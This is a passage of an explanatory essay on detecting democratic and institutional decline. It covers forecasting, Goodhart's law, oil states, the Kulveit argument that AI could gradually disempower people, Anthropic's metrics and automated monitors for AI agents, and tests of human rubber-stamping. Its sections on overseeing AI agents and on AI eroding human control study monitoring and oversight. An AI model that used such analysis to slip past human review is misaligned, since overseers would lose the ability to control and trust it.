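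One of the five correct predictions was also of a trivial change. Albania counted as a liberal democracy in 2016 and an electoral democracy in 2017 because its score on one index had slipped from 0.80 to 0.79, just below the cut-off. In Togo, by contrast, the government had banned protests and imprisoned opposition leaders. The accuracy score counts both as correct predictions of the same kind of event.

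The first real forecast, for 2019 and 2020, ranked Hungary fourth. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2020* (2020) then listed Hungary among seven democracies that had become electoral autocracies between 2018 and 2019, apparently confirming the forecast. A year later, however, V-Dem (2021) dated Hungary's fall to 2018. On the revised date, the forecasters had warned of something that had already happened. The 2021 report also downgraded India, which the forecasters had not ranked in the top ten. They had predicted how V-Dem would classify countries, and V-Dem revises its classifications every year. To score such forecasts fairly, evaluators should decide beforehand which edition of the data to use.

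A risk that counts as high in these forecasts can still be small. Ferrari (2020), in *The Predicting Adverse Regime Transitions (PART)*, explains that a 10% risk for Nicaragua was significant because three quarters of the risk scores lay between 3.8% and 5.6%. A diplomat could use such scores to decide which countries to study more closely. But if the model's estimate was right, a country with Nicaragua's score had a 90% chance of staying in its regime category.

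Experts can also forecast, but they tend to be too pessimistic. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little checked the forecasts American political scientists had given Bright Line Watch for 69 unwelcome events, such as deadly violence over an election result. On average they gave these events a 45% chance, and 22% happened. When individual experts were more than 90% sure, they were right only 61% of the time.

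Little scored each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Answering 50% every time gives an average error of 0.25. The individual experts averaged 0.20, which is worse than the 0.17 that someone who knew the overall rate would have scored by answering 22% every time. The experts' median answer also scored 0.17. Correcting that median for past pessimism reduced the error to 0.10, but the correction seems to be based on the same 69 events, so it may work less well on new ones.

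The median forecast was more useful at the extremes. Only one of the 40 events that the median expert rated below 50% likely happened, while 13 of the 16 rated above 75% did. The experts were fairly good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, even though their probabilities were too high.

### Do institutions recover more slowly before they fail?

The forecasts so far depend on knowing what kind of event to look for. Critical slowing down might provide a more general warning. Near a tipping point, where a small push can move a system into a different state, the system should take longer to recover from small disturbances. A simple equation describes the idea:

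x(next year) = a × x(this year) + new shock

When a disturbance pushes an institution away from its normal condition, a is the share of that disturbance that remains after a year. If a is 0.5, a disturbance of 8 shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. If a is 0.9, it is still 5.8 after three years. As a approaches 1, the institution's distance from normal each year becomes more like the previous year's, and the swings get wider. With shocks of the same size, the variance is about four times as large at 0.9 as at 0.5. An analyst could look for both changes without knowing their cause.

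Early warnings have good evidence behind them in some natural systems. In an experiment described in 2011, the ecologist Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake, and the warning pattern appeared more than a year before the food web had fully changed. The evidence for human societies is thinner. In 2021 Marten Scheffer and colleagues used tree-ring dates to study building activity among the Pueblo peoples of the American Southwest, and found signs of slower recovery before several periods of upheaval. Tests on financial crises have given mixed results.

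Nobody seems to have shown critical slowing down convincingly for a parliament, a court or a central bank. One problem is that data are scarce. With twenty annual scores, the estimate of *a* has a standard error of about 0.2, so an analyst could hardly distinguish 0.5 from 0.7. Expert scores can also create the pattern artificially. V-Dem's election scores, for instance, barely move between elections, so any system measured that way will look slow to change.

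Looking only at cases that ended in collapse can also produce false warning signs. In 2012 the ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated populations that collapsed by chance, without approaching a tipping point. When they looked only at the populations that had collapsed, they often found apparent warning signs. Researchers who study only fallen democracies could be misled in the same way.

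The theory of critical slowing down may not fit many losses of political power. When Octavian marched on Rome, the Senate faced an army, and knowing how quickly the Senate had recovered from earlier disputes would have helped little in predicting the outcome. Other institutions lose power gradually, without reaching a tipping point. It is reasonable to test for critical slowing down where there are monthly or weekly records, but it isn't yet a reliable warning sign.

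### Why a correct warning may bring no response

*Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reviews mathematical models in which elected leaders weaken the checks on their power. In several of these models, voters know what is happening. In Milan Svolik's 2020 model, informed voters care about how close policy is to what they want and how much the leader manipulates elections. Manipulation lowers each voter's utility by ρ², where ρ is its extent on a scale from 0 to 1. Voters who don't care which party wins will desert the leader at the first sign of manipulation. Voters whose utility would be 0.5 lower under the other party's policies will stay until ρ passes about 0.7. A more polarised country has more voters of the second kind, so its leaders can get away with more manipulation.

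In a 2023 model by Zhaotian Luo and Adam Przeworski, voters value democracy only because it lets them replace bad leaders. If they like the current leader much better than any likely replacement, they keep supporting him even as he becomes harder to remove. Voters in either model would learn nothing new from a warning. Germany's Social Democrats were in a similar position in December 1930, when they let Brüning's decrees stand because they feared another election more.

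A warning could have more effect where people are unsure what a government intends. In a 2021 model by Caterina Chiopris, Monika Nalepa and Georg Vanberg, citizens value democracy but can't tell whether a government wants ordinary reform or a permanent hold on power, because either kind may start with the same measures. Citizens can therefore support a leader they would have opposed if they had known his aims.

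Waiting for better evidence, however, makes resistance harder. In *Countering Illiberalism in Liberal Democracies*, Capoccia (2026) calls this a temporal paradox. Early on, defenders of democracy have many ways to resist but are too uncertain about the threat to act together. By the time the threat is obvious, they have fewer ways left.

Suppose one new government in five wants to entrench itself, and that such a government is twice as likely as a reforming one to pass each of three laws. Suppose also that each law makes resistance less likely to succeed.

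| Stage | Chance that it is a power grab | Chance that resistance would succeed | Chance of stopping a real power grab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any law | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| After a lower retirement age for judges | 33% | 45% | 15% |
| After a new media regulator | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| After a new electoral law | 67% | 10% | 7% |

The last column is the product of the previous two. If citizens think resistance is worth the sacrifice and risk only when this figure reaches 20%, they will never act, even as they become steadily more certain of the threat.

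Now suppose they hear a reliable warning before the first law, from a detector that flags 80% of power grabs and 10% of ordinary reforms. Given the warning, the probability of a power grab immediately rises from 20% to 67%, and the chance of stopping a real one rises to 40%. This is the best argument for investing in early warnings, even imperfect ones.

A warning works only if people believe its source. American experts whose probabilities were twice the true rate have given a government's supporters an easy reason to dismiss their next warning. Capoccia adds that the information must be public, because opponents can't coordinate unless they know that others have it too. He also argues that existing institutions can help by providing ready-made tools, so that people don't lose time arguing about what to do. For instance, a law could require a public hearing whenever a government removes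 a judge early, even if most people still think the removal is innocent.

The paradox applies to new threats. A leader who attacked the courts in an earlier term has already revealed a good deal, so the main problem is more likely that his supporters don't mind.

### When people start working to the indicator

The fraud test that officials could beat by choosing random digits is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that an indicator becomes less useful once people are judged by it. The British economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy in 1975. Growth in the money supply had seemed a useful guide to inflation, but when the British government set targets for monetary growth in the early 1980s, the money supply grew much faster than planned while inflation fell.

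Country rankings have the same weakness. The World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking scored countries on things such as how easy it was to start a company, and governments openly competed to climb it. Some changed the rules that the Bank measured without making it much easier to do business. The Bank dropped the ranking in 2021, after investigators found that staff had altered data, including China's, under pressure from their superiors.

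A parliament that wanted to look independent could similarly reject ten minor bills a year, raising the count of rejections without blocking anything the government cared about. A better indicator is hard to fake. El-Hage, Jamal and Piaggio (2026), in *Tracking Tyranny in an Age of Democratic Backsliding*, propose one for courts. Their organisation, the Human Rights Foundation, asks whether the outcome is uncertain when a government's attempt to silence critics or tilt an election comes before the judges. On this basis they count Mexico as a democracy under pressure, because its Supreme Court has repeatedly ruled against the government. They classify Singapore as a hybrid authoritarian regime because its courts, though efficient, rarely if ever rule against the government in politically sensitive cases. Such a judgment is harder to manipulate than a count, but it is also harder for an outsider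 to check.

Using several indicators makes deception more difficult and can reduce false alarms. Suppose researchers have four detectors like the one in the first example, and that their errors are independent:

| Rule for raising the alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 24 | 97 | 20% |
| Any one of four | 30 | 334 | 8% |
| At least two of four | 29 | 51 | 36% |
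| At least three of four | 25 | 4 | 86% |

Requiring three of the four indicators to agree removes nearly all the false alarms. But it makes the system easier to cheat, because a government that keeps two indicators looking healthy will never set it off. If any one indicator were enough to trigger a warning, the government would have to fake all four, but observers would face 334 false alarms.

The improvement also depends on the errors being independent, which they rarely are. If all four scores come from the same experts, shared pessimism can raise them together. Similarly, one decision in a ministry can falsify all four scores if they all come from records that ministry publishes.

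## Would states and companies still respond to people if AI did most of the work?

The signs described so far are things powerful people do to courts, parliaments and the press. Kulveit and colleagues begin instead with what governments and companies need from everyone else. They think this need explains much of why institutions serve people, and that AI could remove it even if nobody attacked an institution or broke a law.

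### Why institutions serve people

People have explicit controls over institutions, such as votes, strikes and boycotts, and implicit ones that come from being needed. A government relies on taxpayers, soldiers, officials who carry out its orders, and a population that mostly obeys without force, so it has reasons to educate people, keep them healthy and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues draw here on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for money and military service. Companies likewise need workers, whose wages also make them customers.

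Soldiers and security officers can refuse an order. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev, members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed. A government with automated forces might not face such refusals.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may compete with people at nearly every kind of mental work. If it does, people's implicit and explicit controls over institutions both weaken. Workers gain little by striking if their employer can replace them, and a boycott has little effect when the people taking part have no money to spend. This could happen without anyone planning it, because a company that keeps people involved in every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure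 from rival states. Institutions would then drift towards other goals, such as profit or staying in power.

Elections could go on as before and ministers would still approve laws, but AI systems would draft those laws and advise ministers on what existing law meant. Owning property might not do much to help people keep power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who were in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

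The weakest step in this argument is the link it draws between being needed and having influence. Foreigners make up about 90% of the workforce in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, yet they can't vote and have very little influence, partly because employers can easily replace any one of them. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, yet pensions are among the largest items of public spending because pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that those votes count only because officials, judges and soldiers would refuse to serve a government that ignored an election. If so, automating the police and the ministries would threaten people's influence more than automating offices and factories.

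### Richer, but with less control

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income, and people decide how to spend 80 of them. After two decades of automation it produces 1,000, and people decide how to spend 200. They can buy two and a half times as much as before, but their share has dropped from 80% to 20%. Companies will increasingly produce for whoever spends the other 800, who could be AI-run businesses buying computers and electricity from one another. If those businesses also bid up the price of land, energy and food until necessities cost five times as much, people's 200 units will buy only what 40 used to, leaving them half as well off as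 they were at the start.

It matters a great deal who spends the other 800 units. Under present law, that income would belong to the companies' owners. If they still controlled it, a few people would have gained power at the expense of everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that owners could keep their shares while AI systems make decisions too fast and complicated for them to follow. Income statistics would look much the same in both cases.

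Relative disempowerment would be hard to notice because it would feel like prosperity. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI gradually takes over all tasks. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Several years of good pay would therefore not show that workers were still in a strong position.

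Culture can also keep its forms while losing its power. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the countries around them. They also point out that beliefs that badly harm their followers have usually died out with them. If AI systems could spread ideas to each other, a harmful belief could survive without healthy human followers.

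### Why one loss may lead to another

Voters could presumably use the government to correct companies that stopped serving people, though Kulveit and colleagues think this might backfire. Suppose a government taxes AI companies heavily and pays every citizen an income. That deals with poverty, but the government no longer needs citizens' taxes, and they now depend on it for their income. The nawab of Bengal depended on the East India Company in the same way once he lived on an allowance from it.

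They also warn that a government protecting people from manipulative AI content would gain more control over what its citizens read and hear. Companies can use their profits to change politics and culture, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

These examples show that a loss in one area can spread, but not that it usually will. The same connections also let people repair damage, as when governments eventually restricted tobacco advertising and taxed cigarettes heavily despite the industry's money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the incentives to adopt AI push in the same direction in every area at once, so people may have no unaffected institution left to use. Whether that is true depends largely on how quickly each area adopts AI.

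### What oil does to governments

Some governments already need little from their people's work. A rentier state lives largely on income such as oil revenue, and Kulveit and colleagues use these states to illustrate their argument. Researchers can therefore test part of the argument against several decades of data.

The political scientist Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) studied 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. It found that countries with larger oil exports relative to their economies had lower democracy scores five years later, even after allowing for income, religion and earlier scores. The pattern was not limited to the Middle East. Ross estimated that oil wealth comparable to Nigeria's or Kuwait's lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. He suggested that oil lets rulers keep taxes low and buy support, pays for stronger security forces, and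 slows the growth of the industrial and service jobs in which people learn to organise.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil states may differ from other countries for reasons unrelated to oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was not a democracy before anyone found oil there. Bad government may also make a country dependent on oil by causing its other industries to fail. They therefore followed individual countries over long periods, some since the nineteenth century. They found that countries did not become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals, and in many of their tests they became slightly more democratic.

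Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the long time span hid the effect. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and collected the money themselves. Andersen and Ross found that oil-rich autocracies were less likely to become democracies after that change. The nationalisations were a good independent reason to divide the data at that date, which matters because researchers can often find a pattern by choosing where to divide their data.

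A 2015 study by Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes narrows the claim further. When they compared each country with its own past, more oil income helped dictatorships survive, mainly by making it harder for a rival group to seize power and set up another dictatorship. Oil income had no clear effect on the chance of democracy.

Oil money probably helps rulers stay in power, but the evidence that it destroys established democracies is much weaker. Norway had a strong parliament and an efficient tax system when it began producing oil in 1971, and it is still one of the most democratic countries in the world.

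Jonathan Weigel (2020) studied a property tax campaign in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in which the government sent collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods. Only about a tenth of owners in those neighbourhoods paid, but residents were about five percentage points more likely than residents elsewhere to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government. This supports the idea that people who face a tax demand also make demands of their own, though attending a meeting does not necessarily change policy.

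### How AI differs from oil

A government that got most of its money from a few AI companies would, like an oil state, lose little revenue if its citizens were unemployed, badly educated or angry, and it could afford to buy the loyalty of anyone it still needed. The Saudi bargain described earlier, with public jobs in return for political silence, could become much more common.

In other ways, AI could leave people worse off than oil does. Even the richest oil state needs police officers to patrol streets and clerks to process visas, and they can refuse orders or leak information. AI could do those jobs instead. Oil exporters also sell to countries where people earn wages. If AI did most of the work everywhere, there would be no large foreign market of wage earners to sell to.

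But private companies own most advanced AI, so a government would have to tax them to fund itself. Andersen and Ross's finding suggests that private ownership matters, because oil seems to have strengthened rulers only after they controlled the profits. A government that relied on five companies for its budget would have to keep them happy. Power might then move to their executives and shareholders rather than the state. A country with no AI companies might have neither the tax revenue nor the bargaining power.

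Despite its oil, Norway's government has always needed taxpayers, because it still taxes wages heavily and saves much of its oil revenue in a fund. This limits Norway's value as a guide to how AI might affect countries that are already democracies, even though it resembles them more than Kuwait does.

Alaska is a closer test. It abolished its income tax in 1980, and for decades most of the state's own general revenue came from oil. Since 1982 it has paid every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built with oil money. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he could. Voters were furious, and Walker gave up his campaign for re-election in 2018. The winner had promised larger payments, but most dividends since have been smaller than under the old formula. Alaskans could still punish a politician, but they largely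 failed to get their money back. Alaska also belongs to the United States, whose courts and army would stop a governor from cancelling elections, a protection that an independent country would not have.

### What can people count now?

Kulveit and colleagues propose a set of indicators, most of which nobody publishes yet:

| Proposed indicator | What exists now |
|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Official figures for most large economies |
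| AI's share of GDP | No separate figure; AI is spread across software, equipment and profits |
| Major company decisions made mainly by AI | A few companies' own estimates |
| Spending by AI systems without supervision | No public total, though payment records could provide one |
| Share of popular content made by AI | Rough estimates from samples |
| Close relationships between people and AI systems | Surveys |
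| Complexity of laws | Word counts and readability scores |
| Use of AI in courts, policy and security | Partial lists from some governments, with little on security |
| Whether voting and protest still change outcomes | Disputed studies, such as those of American policy |

Several of these indicators could change for reasons unrelated to AI. Laws were getting longer well before anyone used AI to write them, and a long law may just cover more cases. A good AI assistant might make a complicated law easier for an ordinary person to use. The last indicator comes closest to measuring effective authority, but it is the hardest to estimate. RAND's proposal to track who belongs to decisive coalitions would help for formal bodies, but not for markets.

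Kulveit and colleagues also want early signs of feedback between areas, such as the use of AI in lobbying. They do not say at what point a loss of influence becomes critical, so none of these indicators has a threshold for concern. The website *Tracking AI Influence* is an attempt to collect such figures in one place.

### Wages and taxes

Labour's share is the part of an economy's income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60% of American GDP and call it remarkably stable for over a century. A narrower series from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which covers businesses outside farming, has been less stable. It was above 60% for most of the second half of the twentieth century but was 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, then the lowest since the series began in 1947. Worldwide, the International Labour Organization estimates a much smaller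 fall, from 53.0% in 2014 to 52.4% in 2024.

Generative AI can't explain most of the decline in workers' share of American income, because much of it happened between 2000 and the early 2010s. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions, cheaper machinery and the growth of very large companies that need few workers for each dollar of sales. Some of the decline may not be real. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin concluded in 2013 that about a third of the fall up to then came from the way statisticians estimated self-employed people's earnings.

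The share of government revenue that comes from work is a more direct measure of how much a government needs its workers. According to the US Treasury, individual income taxes provided 51% of federal revenue in the year to September 2025, payroll taxes 33% and corporate income taxes 9%. About two-thirds of the income on American tax returns is wages. If wages also account for two-thirds of the income tax, work provides about 67% of federal revenue, with 34% from income tax and 33% from payroll taxes. This estimate is crude because the rich pay higher rates and get more of their income from investments. According to the European Commission, taxes on labour provide about half of all tax revenue in the European Union.

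The American government gets far more of its revenue from taxing work than it used to. In the early 1950s, corporate taxes brought in around 30% of federal revenue and payroll taxes about 10%. Payroll taxes then grew to pay for pensions and for health care for older people. Since the 1950s, workers' share of income has fallen while the government's reliance on taxing them has risen, so treating each figure as a measure of workers' political leverage would lead to opposite conclusions.

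Ordinary policy can also move both figures. New tariffs more than doubled customs revenue in 2025, which slightly reduced the share from work. A rising stock market can affect the figures too, because investors pay individual income tax on their gains, so money from an AI boom may be recorded under the same heading as wages. AI would be a more convincing cause if both figures fell together in many countries, and fell most where companies had automated the most work.

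### Using AI is not the same as losing control to it

Even a reliable measure of how much work AI does may not show whether AI is giving people more power or taking it away. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that many proposed metrics have this problem. If AI writes everyone's code, people may have lost control of their software, or they may be getting far more of what they want. In the post's example, an artist has power over a picture if they can produce the one they had in mind, but someone who types a request and picks the best of several results is closer to a curator.

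The post suggests better evidence, such as whether people can predict what a system will do and whether they feel they have lost influence. It also proposes planting errors to see if human supervisors catch them. People's own reports are easy to collect but not very trustworthy here, as the coin-flip experiment with data specialists showed.

*Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code in September 2026. It also reports that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The company did not explain what counts as a contribution, and the two figures are hard to reconcile. If people still wrote a tenth of the code, each engineer would be writing about 4.5 times as much by hand each day as they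 contributed in total in 2024. Either Claude's share is well above 90% or the figures count different things.

The second set of figures covers research as well as code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how developers divide their computing power. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built the first measure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and grouped them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from general instructions while people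 supervise. Claude did not work with full autonomy on anything in the sample.

A modest improvement could have raised the share of work rated "leads" from under 1% to 26% in six months if many tasks were just one step below that level in February. In August, more than 90% of the work was rated at the level of collaboration or higher. The ratings came from a separate copy of Claude, which may make the same mistakes as the copy that did the work.

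More importantly, the measure combines doing the work with deciding what work to do. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the danger as a shift towards AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. Researchers might tell a survey that they supervise Claude whether they choose the question and let it run forty experiments or let it choose the question, though they set the direction only in the first case.

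One internal test at Anthropic comes closer to measuring decisions. It compared Claude's choice of the next step with the human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's choice matched the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The increase gives staff more reason to hand over such choices, but the test doesn't measure how often they do.

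The scale of the work also limits what people can know about it. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main research platform, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. IT之家 reports that automated monitors flag around 100,000 records of agents' work each week and pass about 50 of the most serious to people.

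An engineer who directs 45 times as much code may get far more done than in 2024, so these figures don't show that Anthropic's staff have lost power over what the company builds. One test would be to change the company's priorities and see whether the agents' work changes too, just as the school board's proposals should change when voters want a smaller budget. Another would be to take Claude away for a week and see which projects stop.

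The research organisation METR has estimated something similar to the second test. It spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's findings that the company was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace and that AI tentatively accounted for about 80% of the increase. If those figures are right, the pace without AI would drop from 2 times the earlier rate to about 1.2 times. A company with strong competitors would find that drop very hard to accept, even if its rules allowed it to stop using AI. But estimates of the overall speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, so the loss could also be small.

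Outsiders can't easily check any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators from several organisations, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. That would help, provided the evaluators can publish what they find.

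Software engineers might gain control over their code while losing influence over their employer. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, in part because skilled engineers were hard to replace. If AI could do those engineers' work, each remaining engineer might direct far more software, but management would have less reason to fear resignations. Figures on code would not measure this loss of influence. To detect it, someone would need to record what employees object to and how often management gives way.

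### How fast could this happen?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), agree that AI will transform society, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how quickly it does. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to check that a drug is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI use in safety-critical fields lags decades behind what is technically possible. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reach a related conclusion about government in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), arguing that AI does not promise a bureaucracy truly free of people.

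Anthropic's figures are weak evidence against this view. The company makes the technology, employs people who like using it, and needs no regulator's permission to automate its own programming. Computers can also check much of the work, and Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that can be checked this way and on open-ended ones. When they tested AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Hospitals, courts and tax offices will probably change more slowly than an AI company, though the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe could narrow the difference.

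Slow adoption would give people more time to notice a loss of influence, which matters because resistance becomes harder as a threat becomes clearer. Some obstacles to adoption also give people influence directly. A drug regulator who can refuse approval has effective authority over a pharmaceutical company, however good the company's AI is.

But Kapoor and colleagues do not want to keep every obstacle. They would like regulators to rethink drug testing, for instance by removing barriers to testing drugs in computer simulations. This could benefit patients enormously, and the regulator need not lose any power if officials still examine the evidence and can still refuse approval. If an AI system approved drugs instead and an official only signed the licences, patients might get the same medicines just as quickly, so an observer who measured only the time to approval could not tell the two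 reforms apart.

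## Do people who approve AI decisions still make them?

Governments and companies often promise that a person will approve every important decision that software prepares. For example, an official might sign each drug licence. This protects people only if the approver would notice a bad recommendation and could stop it. Otherwise the approver is rubber-stamping, or approving decisions without a review that could change them.

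### Measuring a review

Three measures can help detect rubber-stamping. The override rate is how often reviewers change or reject a recommendation. Time per case is how long they spend on each recommendation. A planted-error test measures what share of deliberately inserted errors they catch.

Most software already logs overrides, so they are the easiest to count. But a low override rate is ambiguous in the same way as a veto that nobody uses, because the system may simply be right. Suppose three benefit offices each review 1,000 recommendations and change 50 of them:

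| Office | Wrong recommendations | Errors corrected | Good recommendations changed by mistake | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful staff, good system | 50 | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| Tired staff, poor system | 200 | 50 | 0 | 150 |
| Staff who change cases at random, poor system | 200 | 10 | 40 | 190 |

All three offices report an override rate of 5%. Setting a minimum rate would not help, because staff could meet it by overriding decisions at random, an example of Goodhart's law.

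Now suppose an auditor slips 100 recommendations that are known to be wrong into each office's pile. The careful staff should catch about 90 of them, the tired staff about 25, and the staff who change cases at random about 5. The auditor can also use the result to estimate how many real errors there were:

real errors = real errors corrected ÷ share of planted errors caught

The tired staff corrected 50 real errors and caught a quarter of the planted ones, so there were probably about 200 real errors. With only 100 planted errors, the true number could be between about 150 and 300. The estimate also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, which is difficult to ensure when nobody knows what the real ones look like.

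Time per case can reveal approvals made without review, since nobody reads a ten-page file in two seconds. It cannot confirm that a review took place, because someone may have a file open for ten minutes while doing something else.

A good test of human review plants errors in the AI's recommendations, then checks both whether reviewers notice them and whether the final decisions correct them. If a reviewer objects to an error but a supervisor restores the recommendation, the reviewer had no effective authority.

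### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airports have used planted errors to test baggage screeners for more than twenty years. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. If the screener reports a threat, the machine shows that it was a test, and if they let the bag through, it shows what they missed. The software records each screener's score. Missing a test image puts no passenger in danger because the weapon was never in the bag.

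The test images also help screeners stay alert. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of cluttered luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Real bombs are far rarer still. Frequent test images make threats seem more common, which is good for security, but screeners' scores may be higher than the share of threats they would catch without the tests.

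Screeners can also get used to the stored pictures. In 2015, leaked results showed that undercover investigators had carried mock weapons and explosives through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. This suggests that an organisation needs occasional tests of a kind its staff have never seen, although the attempts tested body searches as well as X-rays and so do not directly check the image scores.

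An office that reviews AI recommendations could copy most of this. It would have to reveal each planted error before anyone acted on it, since wrongly stopping someone's benefits could harm them.

### Clerks, police officers and doctors

The best-known cases of possible rubber-stamping involve simple software rather than modern AI. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and human rights, each piece of information about a person was scored from 0 to 8. Much of this information came from an interview with fixed answers. One question, about the main obstacle to finding work, had 22 possible answers, according to HIIG, a Berlin research institute. The system put 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

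Clerks could change the profile, but they reportedly did so in only about 0.58% of cases. This figure is less well documented than those for the other cases. It may also understate how often clerks used their own judgment, because they conducted the interviews too. A clerk who wanted a different profile could have picked a different answer from the list before the score appeared, and nobody would have recorded that as an override. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the system lacked a proper basis in statute, and the government dropped it the following year.

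Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess how likely a woman who reports domestic violence is to be attacked again by the same man. The system uses 35 questions to place each woman in one of five categories, from negligible to extreme risk, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. An officer follows up a high-risk case within a week but has up to 30 days for a medium-risk one. Lina, the woman in the title, was killed three weeks after she went to the police.

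Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) describes VioGén as a fairly simple statistical system that gives different weights to different answers. It cites a 2014 study that found police left the score unchanged 95% of the time. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, also gives 95% and attributes it to officials. It is unclear whether anyone had measured the rate again since 2014. Spain had more than 100,000 active cases in late 2024, so a 5% override rate would mean that officers had changed several thousand women's scores.

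Judges reviewed 98 cases in which a man killed a woman whom VioGén had assessed, and the New York Times found that the system had rated 55 of the women as being at negligible or low risk. About 85% of all the women in the system had low scores, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). If those figures are comparable, women in the higher categories were roughly four times as likely to be killed as those in the lower ones. The comparison is crude because the deaths and the active cases cover different years, but it suggests that the score was informative even though it missed more than half of the killings in the review.

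Police officers can hardly learn from experience when to distrust a VioGén risk score. Partners or former partners killed at least 247 women in Spain after a VioGén assessment between 2007 and 2024, or about 15 a year, so most officers will never see a low score followed by a killing. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers question the score less when they have more work.

A legal article by del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which officers overrode VioGén. The system had rated a woman's risk as low, and the officers reduced it to none without making further inquiries. In 2020, a Spanish court held the interior ministry responsible for failing to protect her properly. In a count of overrides, those officers would look more independent than colleagues who read the whole file and agreed with the score. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* describes officers as having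 the power to raise the score. If they could only raise it, they could not have made this mistake.

Moving authority from officers to a questionnaire may also have helped some women, since an officer who doubts a victim's story can't dismiss her as easily if the system rates her at high risk. Even critics told the BBC that a standard system makes sense. An instruction from the interior ministry's Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025) changed the system in January 2025, and the new version can no longer rate a woman as facing no risk. But Juan José Medina, a criminologist in Seville, told the BBC that nobody has good answers about how officers use the score. The ministry could find out by giving officers invented case files with scores that are clearly too low.

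The best evidence on time per case is from the American health insurer Cigna. The investigative news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused to pay more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in that period, which would take about 40 hours at the same speed. A former Cigna doctor said that refusing 50 claims took ten seconds.

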